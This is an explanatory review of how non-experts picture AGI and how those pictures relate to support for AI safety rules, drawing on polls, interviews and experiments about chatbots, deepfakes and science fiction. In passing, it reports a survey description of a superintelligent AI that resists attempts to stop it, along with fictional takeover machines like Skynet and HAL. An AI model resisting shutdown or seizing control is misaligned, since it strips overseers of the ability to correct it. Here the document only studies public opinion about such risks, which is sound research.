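# How non-experts picture AGI, and how those pictures affect support for AI safety policy

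## AGI, mental models and how researchers measure them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Both terms come from specialists, but pollsters now use them to ask the public whether such systems are dangerous and whether governments should regulate, slow or ban them.

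People who do not work on AI picture very different things when they answer questions about it. Some think of a chatbot they have used, others of a film robot or a faked video, and some of a machine unlike anything they have used. Psychologists call such a picture a mental model. Researchers have begun to ask whether a person's mental model predicts which AI safety rules they support, and whether a message that changes the mental model also changes that support. Much of their evidence concerns "AI" in general rather than AGI by name. It may not apply to AGI, because it is unsettled whether people see AGI as a separate technology from today's AI.

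### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

AGI has no single agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses cognitive rather than economic criteria, requiring an AI to match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills. It deliberately leaves out movement and touch, so someone who pictures AGI as a walking robot is including something this definition does not require. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures against rushing to build superintelligence, describes it as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive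 tasks".

Specialists disagree on whether current systems already qualify as AGI, largely because they define AGI differently. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim that AGI had arrived against six approaches to defining it, and only the approach based on task performance supported the claim. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that today's language models qualify because, in Johnson's summary for the University of California, no individual human knows everything either. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high test scores are not the same as flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. After OpenAI's president described the September 2026 release of the model GPT-6 Astra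 as the start of an "AGI era", AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that there was no generally accepted test that could settle the matter.

The meaning of "AGI" has also changed in ordinary use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who now use the term mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. He considers generality separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People answering the same poll question about "AGI" can therefore be thinking of human-level, superhuman or conscious machines.

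### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's internal picture of what a thing is and how it behaves, which they use to predict and judge it. For example, suppose two people each come home to a cold house and want it at 20 degrees. One thinks the thermostat is a valve that lets out more heat the further you turn it, so she sets it to 28 to warm the house faster. The other thinks it is a switch that keeps the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, so he sets it to 20. With a simple boiler, he is right. Her room warms no faster than his, and it overshoots 20 degrees, so she pays for extra fuel.

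A mental model differs from both an attitude and factual knowledge. An attitude is a judgment for or against something, and two people with different models of a thermostat may both like theirs. Factual knowledge consists of items that could be marked right or wrong on a quiz, and the two people may share most of that too, including the make of the boiler and the size of last month's bill. The line between models and facts is not perfectly sharp, because "a thermostat works as a switch" is itself a fact that a person can know. But unlike a list of facts, a model yields predictions for situations nobody has asked about yet.

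A pollster who measures only how worried people are about AGI can't distinguish between equally worried people who want different laws. For example, someone who pictures an unreliable chatbot might want accuracy tests, while someone who pictures a machine with its own aims might want a ban on building it.

A person also holds several mental models at once. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, distinguish generic models ("AI") from specific ones ("ChatGPT", "friendly"), and say a cue in the situation can activate one rather than another. They cite earlier work in which people trusted automated decisions more when they had a specific field in mind, such as justice or public health, while the generic label "AI" made them warier. Using the word "AI" in a poll question may therefore partly create the mental model that the poll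 measures.

### Why polls on AI are hard to read

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Most of the difficulties they describe also apply to the study of mental models. They write that AI "is not just one thing", since the label covers driverless cars, chatbots, face recognition and much else. Yet most of the roughly 1,800 survey questions in the database they used, which date from 2014 to 2023, concern AI in general. By their count, 88% of questions are about what people think, 4% about what they feel and 7% about what they do. The 88% includes both beliefs about what AI is and judgements of whether it is good, which researchers studying mental models need to separate.

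Only 11% of the questions offer a "don't know" option. Without one, people who have no opinion still pick an answer, and one theory in political science holds that respondents average over whatever considerations happen to come to mind. If so, someone who has just read about a faked video will answer a question about AGI partly based on that video. Defining the terms in a question may influence the answer, but without definitions pollsters cannot be sure what respondents took the question to mean.

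Survey answers also contain noise. Around 4% of people tell pollsters that lizardmen control the world. When the polling company Ipsos asked in 2022 about a political candidate it had made up, 6% of respondents claimed to know a great deal about the candidate and another 6% a fair amount. A finding that 5% of the public holds some odd belief about AGI may therefore be noise. Dreksler and colleagues recommend averaging answers to several questions into an index, which partly cancels out the effects of any one question's wording, but 65% of the surveys in the database rely on single questions.

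Sample size matters more here than in an ordinary poll. A good random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If only 120 of them hold a particular picture of AGI, the margin for that group is about 9 points, and many differences in policy support between such groups are smaller than that.

### Four ways to study the picture itself

The cheapest method is an open survey question, such as "What comes to mind when you hear 'artificial general intelligence'?" Respondents answer in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into categories and count them. With a representative sample, the counts estimate how common each first association is in the population. The essay *What Do People Really Think About AI?* gives a reason to ask such questions: where polls find experts and the public far apart on AI, the two groups "might be reasoning about different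 things entirely". But a first association is weak evidence of a person's mental model, because someone who types "Terminator" may expect AGI to resemble the machine in the film or may only be naming the last film they saw about AI.

In interviews and focus groups (guided discussions among a handful of people), researchers can ask follow-up questions. The answers show how a person thinks AGI works, what they expect it to do, where they got the idea, and where it contradicts something they said earlier. No other method reveals a person's mental model in as much detail. However, these studies usually involve only a few dozen people, who are rarely chosen at random, so if eight of twenty interviewees share a view, researchers can't conclude that 40% of a country does. In a focus group, one confident speaker can also influence how everyone else pictures AGI.

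Statistical grouping also uses closed questions, but looks for patterns across many of them. Respondents might rate twenty statements saying, for example, that AGI would have feelings, obey its maker or have a body. A program then groups people who gave similar answers, often using cluster analysis or latent class analysis. The researcher learns roughly how many people share each pattern and can compare the groups' views on a rule. But the program will nearly always find groups, and the researcher decides how many to keep and what to call them. No group can form around an idea that was missing from the statements.

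In an experiment, researchers give people a mental picture of AI and see how they react. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 2,702 people, in which they described an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither, and compared the reactions. Of the four methods, only experiments can show that a picture has an effect. But they don't show how many people already hold that picture, and a newly formed picture may not affect people the same way as one they have held for years. The description can also change more than the experimenter intended. In these experiments, describing the AI as sentient also made readers think it was more autonomous.

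### Correlation, effect sizes and the habit of agreeing

Surveys without an experiment yield correlations, that is, answers that go together across people. Take 800 invented respondents, half of whom picture a film robot when they think of AGI and half a chatbot. In the robot group 60% favour a pause in AI development, and in the chatbot group 40% do. It looks as if the robot picture makes people want a pause. Now split both groups by whether they trust technology companies:

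| Share who favour a pause | Distrust the companies | Trust the companies | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture a film robot | 210 of 300 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Picture a chatbot | 70 of 100 (70%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

Among people with the same level of trust, support for a pause doesn't depend on how they picture AGI. Distrustful people are more likely to picture it as a robot, but 70% of them favour a pause whichever picture they hold.

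Random assignment avoids this problem. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide who reads a text about robots and who reads one about chatbots, each half of the sample will contain about 200 distrustful and 200 trusting people, and about 50% of each half will favour a pause. The 20-point gap disappears because, in this invented population, the picture has no effect on support for a pause. Without an experiment, a researcher can still compare people who share a trait, as the table does, but only for traits she measured.

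Since studies use different answer scales, researchers often convert results into standard deviations, the usual measure of how far answers spread. Suppose support for a rule averages 4.6 on a seven-point scale in a control group and 4.9 among people who read a warning, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standardised effect is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Small effects can still matter in politics. If answers follow a bell curve and exactly half the control group supports the rule, a shift of 0.2 raises that share to about 58%. Researchers also report slopes in standard deviations, so a slope of 0.2 between perceived risk and support means that people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk are, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher on support.

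Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If 20 of 100 respondents agree with every statement and the other 80 split evenly on each one, 60% will agree that AGI will be dangerous, and 60% will also agree that it will be safe.

The habit can also produce correlations between otherwise unrelated answers. Suppose the same 100 people respond to a second statement, that the government should ban AGI, and the 80 answer it without regard to what they said about danger. Of the 60 people who agreed that AGI is dangerous, 40 agree with the ban (67%), compared with 20 of the 40 who disagreed (50%). The correlation is about 0.17, and all of it comes from yea-saying. Researchers can guard against this by wording half of their statements in the opposite direction, or by making people choose between two statements.

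### From picture to perceived risk to support

Most of these studies test all or part of the idea that a person's picture of AGI affects how likely or serious they think harm from it is (perceived risk), which in turn affects whether they favour a specific rule, ban or pause (policy support). Some evidence supports the second step for AI in general. Pauketat and colleagues cite surveys in which people who perceived more risk from AI were also more likely to favour slowing its development and banning work on sentient AI. These findings are correlations, so the problems just described apply to them too.

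An effect on perceived risk shrinks as it carries through to policy support. If a text raises perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk raises support by 0.4 standard deviations, the text should raise support by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations through perceived risk. An experiment needs roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so a study of a few hundred people that finds a change in perceived risk but not in support doesn't rule out this effect. Experiments also test the step from perceived risk to support less well than the step from text to perceived risk. Researchers randomly assign the picture of AGI that people read, but not how much risk they perceive, so the link between perceived risk and support is still a correlation even within an experiment.

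The main rival explanation is that something more general drives all three. Distrust of technology companies, for example, may lead people to imagine AGI as sinister, rate its risks as high and favour any restriction a pollster offers them. Dreksler and colleagues report that trust matters for the acceptance of other new technologies, and they expect general optimism or pessimism about technology to predict attitudes to AI at least somewhat. They also raise the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by their general good or bad feeling about it. This could explain why people who see large risks in a technology tend to see small benefits in it, even though many technologies plausibly have plenty of both.

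Research on climate policy is another reason for caution. Dreksler and colleagues describe a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 89 datasets, in which the strongest predictors of support for a climate policy were people's beliefs about its fairness and effectiveness. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support. If AI policy is similar, support for a rule could depend more on whether people think it is fair and effective than on how they picture AI.

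The chain and its rival predict different results. If people's picture of AGI matters in its own right, it should still correlate with policy support among people who trust companies equally and are equally enthusiastic about technology, and giving people a new picture should change their support at least a little. If trust or general feeling fully explains the link, that correlation should shrink to about zero and the new picture should not change support.

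## What people picture when asked about AI, and where deepfakes come in

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults to name "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 29% named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7% named images and videos. The question didn't mention AGI, but the answers are probably the best evidence on what Americans think of first when asked about AI, because the sample is large and representative and people answered in their own words.

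The other answers were scattered. Six percent named generative AI or large language models (the technology behind chatbots), 4% named the internet or technology in general, and 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a type of AI. Fewer than one person in 200 named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and so come closer than ordinary chatbots to OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. Another 16% gave answers that fit none of Pew's categories, and 8% gave no answer.

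Robots ranked higher in earlier polls. In August 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens to define AI in their own words and then pick the closest match from a list. The most common choice was "robotic automation systems", with 20% (*AI Technologies*, 2023). In March 2024, YouGov offered 1,073 people a shorter list, and robots again came first, with 21% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

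| First association with "AI" | YouGov, August 2023 (from a list) | YouGov, March 2024 (from a list) | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 (own words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10% (customer support only) | 19% | 29% |
| Text generation | 13% | 12% | 6% (generative AI and language models) |
| Robots | 20% | 21% | 8% (with science fiction) |
| Images | 5% | 9% | 7% (with videos) |
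| Virtual assistants | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| Not sure or no answer | 18% | 13% | 8% |

The figures of 21% and 8%, taken two years apart, do not show that the share of Americans who picture robots fell that much. A list reminds people of things they would not otherwise have thought of, and "robotic automation systems" could mean a factory arm as easily as a film robot. In YouGov's analysis of the open answers from 2023, chatbots were already among the most common themes, along with robots and virtual assistants.

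Still, more people probably picture chatbots now than before. Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, while 33% had ever used one in August 2024, although the question wording changed in between. Age differences in the 2023 poll also suggest this shift. In that poll, 21% of people under 30 picked text generation tools, compared with 5% of people aged 65 and over, while 19% of the younger group and 25% of the older group picked robotic systems. People with little experience of AI may therefore picture robots, and films are one likely source of that image.

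People who answer "chatbot" to Pew's question can still have different mental models of how AI works, which the question doesn't measure. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,301 US adults from August 2025 in which 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but 45% thought AI looks up its answers in a database. Someone who believes that would expect a chatbot to fail when an entry is missing or out of date, and might find it hard to see how anything similar could become AGI.

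### What 500 people had in mind when they judged AI

On 30 October 2025, a research firm called Second Raven used a standard Ipsos question to ask 500 US adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked each person what they had been picturing when they answered.

According to the firm's essay, *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, most people had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had in mind virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some were thinking of AI in abstract or futuristic terms. But the firm found a bigger divide between people who considered only how AI affects individuals, for example by saving them time, and the 36% who also considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses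 or surveillance:

| What people considered | Share of sample | AI has more benefits | AI does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects on individuals only | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31, or about 51%, which matches the 50% who agreed overall, allowing for rounding. The 31-point gap between the groups is far too large to be chance. With about 320 people in one group and 180 in the other, its margin of error is about 9 points.

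The cause of the gap is less clear. The essay states that the outcomes were "determined entirely by what the respondent was thinking about", but Second Raven did not randomly assign anyone to think about society. People who already dislike AI may be more likely to bring up its effects on society. The interview also came after the rating, so someone who had just disagreed with the statement may have mentioned job losses to justify that answer. Second Raven has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells this kind of research and the essay promotes AI interviews as an improvement on ordinary polls.

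The essay also uses the divide to explain why two 2025 polls seem to conflict. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks (42% to 41%), while Pew found 50% more concerned than excited and only 10% more excited. Second Raven asked its sample only the Ipsos question, so it didn't test this explanation. Its result was also 50% to 20% rather than an even split. Because the question asks whether people agree with a statement, a general tendency to agree could have added to the 50%.

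Studies that asked the same people about both themselves and society give better evidence that the distinction matters. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 people in the US in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. It found that 35% expressed high concern about their own lives and 55% about society. 43% of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Pew found a similar pattern in a representative sample, where 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

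These comparisons are within the same group of people, so differences between optimists and pessimists can't explain them. Second Raven is therefore probably right that people judge AI more harshly when they think about society, though perhaps not by as much as 31 points. People may also be gloomier about society than about themselves on any subject. This matters for AI policy because two people who both picture ChatGPT can disagree about AI when one is thinking about her own work and the other about the labour market. However, Second Raven asked about benefits and drawbacks, so its study doesn't show whether people who think about society also want stricter rules.

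### Do people confuse AGI with deepfakes?

A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or audio recording of someone saying or doing something they never did. People often mention deepfakes when they talk about the dangers of AI, so some people who are asked about AGI may be thinking of deepfakes when they answer.

No published study appears to have directly recorded people confusing AGI with deepfakes. A researcher would have to ask a representative sample an open question about AGI and count how many people describe fake media. The closest studies either ask what AGI stands for, but not what people think it does, or ask about deepfakes without mentioning AGI.

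Many people don't recognise the term "AGI", which leaves room for confusion. In late 2024 the blogger nablatheta, in *My hobby*, asked 38 people at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, what the letters stand for. Only 63% knew. Wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". Nablatheta also asked people in the street, and the results suggested that almost no ordinary Americans know. The questioning was informal, but polling on a related term also suggests that people don't learn the vocabulary just by using AI products. In April 2026 YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and only 41% of those who used AI daily, could say what "LLM" (large language model) stands for.

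Someone who mistakenly thinks "AGI" stands for "artificial generative intelligence" could easily think of fake videos, because "generative AI" is the usual name for software that produces text, images and video. This explanation is only a guess, and nablatheta didn't ask anyone what they thought such a system would do.

People are much more familiar with the word "deepfake" than with "AGI". *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,403 people in the UK and found that most had heard of deepfakes and knew what the term meant. That probably means few people would call a fake video of a politician AGI, but someone who doesn't know what "AGI" means might assume it refers to an AI harm they do know, such as deepfakes.

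Pew's results suggest that few people equate AI in general with deepfakes. Only 7% thought first of images and videos, a category that may include AI art and video tools as well as fakes, and another 1% named scams, fraud or impersonation. Even if all of them were thinking of deepfakes, they would make up about 8% of the public. Some people in Pew's "other" and "negative views" categories may also have mentioned fakes, but many more people almost certainly thought of chatbots. The figure for AGI could be higher, since the term is unfamiliar and people have less information to draw on.

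### Three reasons for mentioning deepfakes

Suppose a pollster asks a woman what worries her most about AGI, and she answers "fake videos". She may think AGI means the software that makes them. She may realise that AGI is something else but have no view on it, so she mentions the AI harm she has heard most about. Or she may understand what AGI is and believe that fake videos will do more damage. A pollster who records only her answer cannot tell which of these is true.

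Deepfakes rank near the top of people's concerns about AI. Travis M. asked the 403 participants in the Clearer Thinking study to rate 16 possible concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). AI misinformation, including deepfakes, came first. The use of AI for scams or manipulation, including faking the voice of someone you know, came second. Authoritarian control was third and job losses fourth, while superintelligence came 13th.

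Confusion is unlikely to explain this ranking. Participants read a definition of each concern before rating it, and superintelligence was defined as an AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation. A randomly chosen half also read a longer description of every concern. For superintelligence, this explained how such an AI might resist attempts to stop it and could end all life on Earth. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If many people had misunderstood what they were rating, the longer descriptions should have made more difference. However, the published comparison is for the average across all concerns, not for superintelligence alone.

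The ranking has other weaknesses. The definition of superintelligence called it a "hypothetical scenario", while the definition of misinformation mentioned harm to public trust and democracy without any such qualification. This may have made superintelligence seem less pressing. Misinformation also covered fabricated text and swarms of online bots, so the ranking doesn't show how highly people would have placed deepfakes alone. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. Misinformation is clearly ahead of superintelligence, but many of the concerns in the middle are too close together to order reliably.

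How a survey describes the more futuristic danger also matters. In a US poll that nablatheta ran through an online polling service, 70% were worried about misinformation and deepfakes, but 57% were worried about losing control of AI and 56% about job losses and lower wages. Environmental impact came next, at 38%. So people who put deepfakes first don't necessarily dismiss the dangers that specialists associate with AGI. The Clearer Thinking data also support this, since every pair of concerns was positively correlated (0.48 on average), and participants who worried more about deepfakes tended to worry more about superintelligence. Some of that correlation may come from participants rating everything highly.

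People also bring up deepfakes when they aren't choosing from a list. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 US adults to open questions, starting with how they felt about AI. The most common worries were weak regulation, job losses, and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Because only 7% of respondents in Pew's survey thought first of images and videos, this suggests that people think of deepfakes more as something to fear from AI than as what AI is.

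People are probably not just naming the harm they have heard most about. When the polling company Public First asked Americans which AI risks they were familiar with and, separately, which ones worried them, they were most familiar with unemployment but most worried about misinformation. Familiarity may still play a part, since people must have heard of deepfakes to worry about them. nablatheta suspects that deepfakes rank high because anyone can see how much of the internet AI-generated material now fills.

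Interviews give a better idea of why deepfakes worry people so much. For *One Video Could Start a War*, Verma interviewed 33 US adults about what deepfakes would do to society. The main themes included more political misinformation, deeper polarisation, more conspiracy videos, harm to marginalised groups, and children being too easy to deceive, though interviewees also saw some positive uses. As the title suggests, people can consider deepfakes a catastrophic danger without picturing a machine that acts on its own. But Verma asked about deepfakes specifically, so the interviews can't show whether these people would consider AGI more or less dangerous. *The public mental representations of deepfake technology* (Caci, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation, because it analysed what people wrote about deepfakes on the question-and-answer site Quora.

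Denia and Durant (2026), in *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, ran focus groups in the US to see whether people's closeness to deepfake technology affected their attitudes to it. The groups that were closer to it had more positive and more nuanced views. Being close to the technology is different from hearing a lot about its harm, since someone could learn about the harm from news reports and still know little about the technology. If the finding holds more widely, some of the worry about deepfakes could fade as people get used to them. But it's also possible that people get close to the technology because they already like it.

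Overall, the evidence fits best with the idea that people regard deepfakes as the more pressing danger, and there is little sign that they mistake them for AGI. People can find deepfakes more pressing without thinking they are worse. Someone who is sure that deepfakes will do moderate harm this year, and who thinks there is a small chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, might rate her concern about deepfakes higher because she gives more weight to likelihood or timing than to severity. None of these surveys asked about likelihood, timing and severity separately.

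### Which rules each reason would favour

The distinction matters in practice because different rules address different dangers. Requiring those who produce or publish AI-generated material to label it might help people recognise a fake video, but it would do nothing about an AI that pursues harmful goals. Requiring developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release could catch some models that are hard to control, but it would do little about deepfakes made with tools already available.

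| Why she mentions deepfakes when asked about AGI | Rules she would probably favour | What would probably change her answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She thinks AGI is software for making fakes | Labels on fakes, or a "ban on AGI" that she takes to be a ban on fakes | Learning what AGI means |
| Fakes are the AI harm she has heard most about | Labels, but also testing if the pollster describes it | News about a different harm |
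| She thinks fakes will do more damage than AGI | Labels ahead of testing, if she has to choose | Evidence about which danger is greater |

These are predictions rather than findings, and they hold only if other things are equal. Someone who distrusts the government might oppose all of these rules however much they fear deepfakes. The same rule can also address more than one danger. A pre-release test could check whether a video model refuses to imitate real people, so someone worried only about deepfakes would have good reason to support testing. Strong support for testing in a poll therefore isn't evidence that the public is worried about AGI.

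Early polling suggests that people condemn deepfakes as something other people do with AI. In August 2023, YouGov asked about the morality of 20 uses of AI, showing each respondent 10 of them. Respondents were most likely to say that creating deepfakes in journalism is never acceptable (63%), followed by impersonating another person's voice or appearance (59%). Someone who thinks this way may want penalties for the people who make fakes, which neither labelling nor testing would provide. Respondents also expressed fear of human misuse in the 2026 polls on specific rules.

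No study appears to have tested whether people who confuse AGI with deepfakes, or who fear deepfakes more, support different rules from everyone else. Several studies cover part of the question. *Behind the Deepfake* asked what social media platforms and the government should do about harmful deepfakes, but not about AGI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined how trust and perceived risk from AI relate to support for slowing development and banning some advanced AI, but not to support for labelling.

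*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between two invented proposals for regulating AI. It randomly and independently varied whether each proposal aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether the government or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. This makes it possible to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Another study could adapt the method to the question here by adding labelling and testing, which the experiment did not include, and first asking respondents which danger they have in mind.

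Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed people a news article about a proposed public policy, with or without a label attributing it to AI. The label made readers consider the article less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy. It didn't change their support for the policy or make them more concerned about misinformation online. Labels can therefore make people more sceptical of a particular item, which is what someone worried about deepfakes would want, but they could also make people doubt accurate material that comes from AI.

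Existing polls could provide a rough first test. In March 2024 YouGov asked 1,073 people what they first associated with AI and whether it should be more regulated, and 67% wanted more regulation. The published tables break answers down by characteristics such as age, party and income, but not by what people pictured. Only about 225 people pictured robots and 204 pictured chatbots, so comparing the two groups would reliably detect only a gap of roughly 18 percentage points or more. Pew's 2026 survey is larger and also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and 63% said it was. Comparing the roughly 410 people who named robots with the roughly 360 who named images and videos should be enough to detect a gap of about 12 points. Either comparison would still show only a correlation, and would be about AI in general rather than AGI.

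An experiment could test whether people confuse AGI with deepfakes. Researchers could ask everyone whether the government should ban AGI, but first give a randomly chosen half a one-sentence definition of it. They would then ask both groups what they had pictured and whether they would prefer labels on fakes or tests before release. If many people in the group without a definition described fake videos, that would be the first direct evidence of the confusion. If support for the ban differed between the groups, that would show that support in polls depends partly on what people take "AGI" to mean.

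## Science fiction as a source of beliefs about AGI

Only 8% of Americans thought first of robots or science fiction when Pew asked about AI in 2026. Films may still influence what people expect of more advanced AI, since nobody has first-hand experience of superintelligence. People can instead draw on half a century of films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), with its murderous computer HAL 9000, to the *Terminator* series, in which the defence system Skynet takes over the world.

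Fiction could influence beliefs about AGI in several ways. Vivid examples can make an out-of-control machine easy to picture. Fiction can also give machines motives and bodies, so that people expect an angry robot and overlook dangerous software. It can supply a plot in which machines serve people and then revolt. Or it can make the risk seem unreal, because it sounds like something from a film. If the same film makes one viewer more afraid of AGI and another less willing to take it seriously, the effects could cancel out in a survey that compares averages.

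The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), argue that people build "synthetic experiences" out of stories, and that these experiences affect how they understand the world and act in politics. They reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) applies similar psychology to new technologies, arguing that stories can change which developments people consider likely and how heavily they weigh the risks.

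### What American viewers believed

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. They showed clips from films and games, including *Terminator 2* and *Her*, and asked whether anything similar could really happen. The discussions helped them write a survey about AI, not AGI. In spring 2020, 1,222 US residents took the survey, with quotas for age, education and gender.

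Many people associated AI with images from films, but far fewer held film-like beliefs about it. When asked for one word to describe AI, 37% answered with robots or androids. From a list of images, 53% chose helpful robots and 43% killer robots. Only 19% ticked "take over the world" in a list of things AI can do, compared with 51% for replacing human jobs and 44% for running surveillance on people. The word "can" is ambiguous. Some people may have been judging the AI of 2020 and others any AI that might ever exist, so the 19% is a poor estimate of how many expected a takeover.

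In the survey, 46% of people said they got information about AI from entertainment, almost as many as named the news (47%). The survey did not measure how much science fiction they watched. People who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who named the news. Both questions let people tick as many boxes as they liked, so these links could arise just because some people tick more boxes than others. That habit would tend to create a link between entertainment and takeover too, which makes the absence of one more informative.

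Beliefs about AI were more closely related to whether people thought the entertainment industry portrays it realistically:

| Belief about AI | Screen AI is realistic | Screen AI is unrealistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about AI's future | 83% | 64% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
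| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

These shares come from the counts that Nader and colleagues published, and the first two rows leave out people with no view either way. The paper describes people who find screen AI realistic as nearly four times more likely to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, but that figure is an odds ratio (153 to 208 against 23 to 126). The share who imagined such a relationship was about 2.7 times as high.

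People who agreed that on-screen AI is realistic and people who disagreed differed by only 5 percentage points on whether AI could take over the world, which is weak evidence of a real difference because the margin of error is about 7 points. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, perhaps because its test also included the many people who neither agreed nor disagreed. By subtraction, only about 15% of that group thought AI could take over the world, a smaller share than in either of the other groups.

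Even a reliable gap would be weak evidence that films affect beliefs, since someone who already believes that AI could take over the world has good reason to call films about it realistic. It also matters which films people had in mind. Most respondents considered *Black Mirror* (57%) and *Her* (54%) realistic, but only 35% said so of the *Terminator* series. *Her* is about a man who falls in love with an AI, which may be why the largest gap in the table is for affection.

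### How Hungarian students used films to imagine the future

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied a technical subject. Thirty took part between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a different thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. These separate questions distinguished what students could imagine from what they believed, which the Texas survey could not do.

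Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction spontaneously, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them still mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." About a third used a film as shorthand and left the interviewer to infer the details, including one who described the bad future simply as "Like the Matrix!"

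The students had more trouble describing good futures. They hoped for better healthcare and schools, or for robots that would cook and clean, but most of their answers were brief or vague, and very few mentioned a film. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories about AI. That is plausible, but disasters may be easier to imagine on any subject. The study didn't ask about another topic, such as new medicines, for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from science fiction. The interviewers also mentioned robots in their questions, which probably made the students think of robot films.

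Students in the second wave relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they reasoned more from that experience. They talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions. In the first wave, students often assumed that AI wouldn't be truly creative for the foreseeable future, if ever. By the second wave, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some worried that AI was already encroaching on the arts.

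Some students thought using a chatbot showed how much films exaggerate, while others wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently. The article gives no counts for these changes. The two waves of interviews involved different people, and AI was much more prominent in the news by the second, so it's hard to say how much of the shift came from the students' own use of chatbots. But the shift fits the polls in which Americans became more likely to think of chatbots when asked about AI.

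### Which of these effects have evidence

There is strong evidence that fiction supplies vivid examples, at least among these students, who named films even when they disliked them.

There is less reason to think that fiction convinces people AI must have motives and a body. The students' bad futures were mostly about sentient machines that rise up, so they did picture AI with motives. But in the survey by Nader and colleagues, only 16% thought of AI as having a body, while 51% said it depended on the context, so many people can evidently picture a robot without believing that AI has to be one. Most (59%) didn't think of AI as having a predominant gender, although films tend to make AI characters male or female. Only 7% thought AI could feel emotion.

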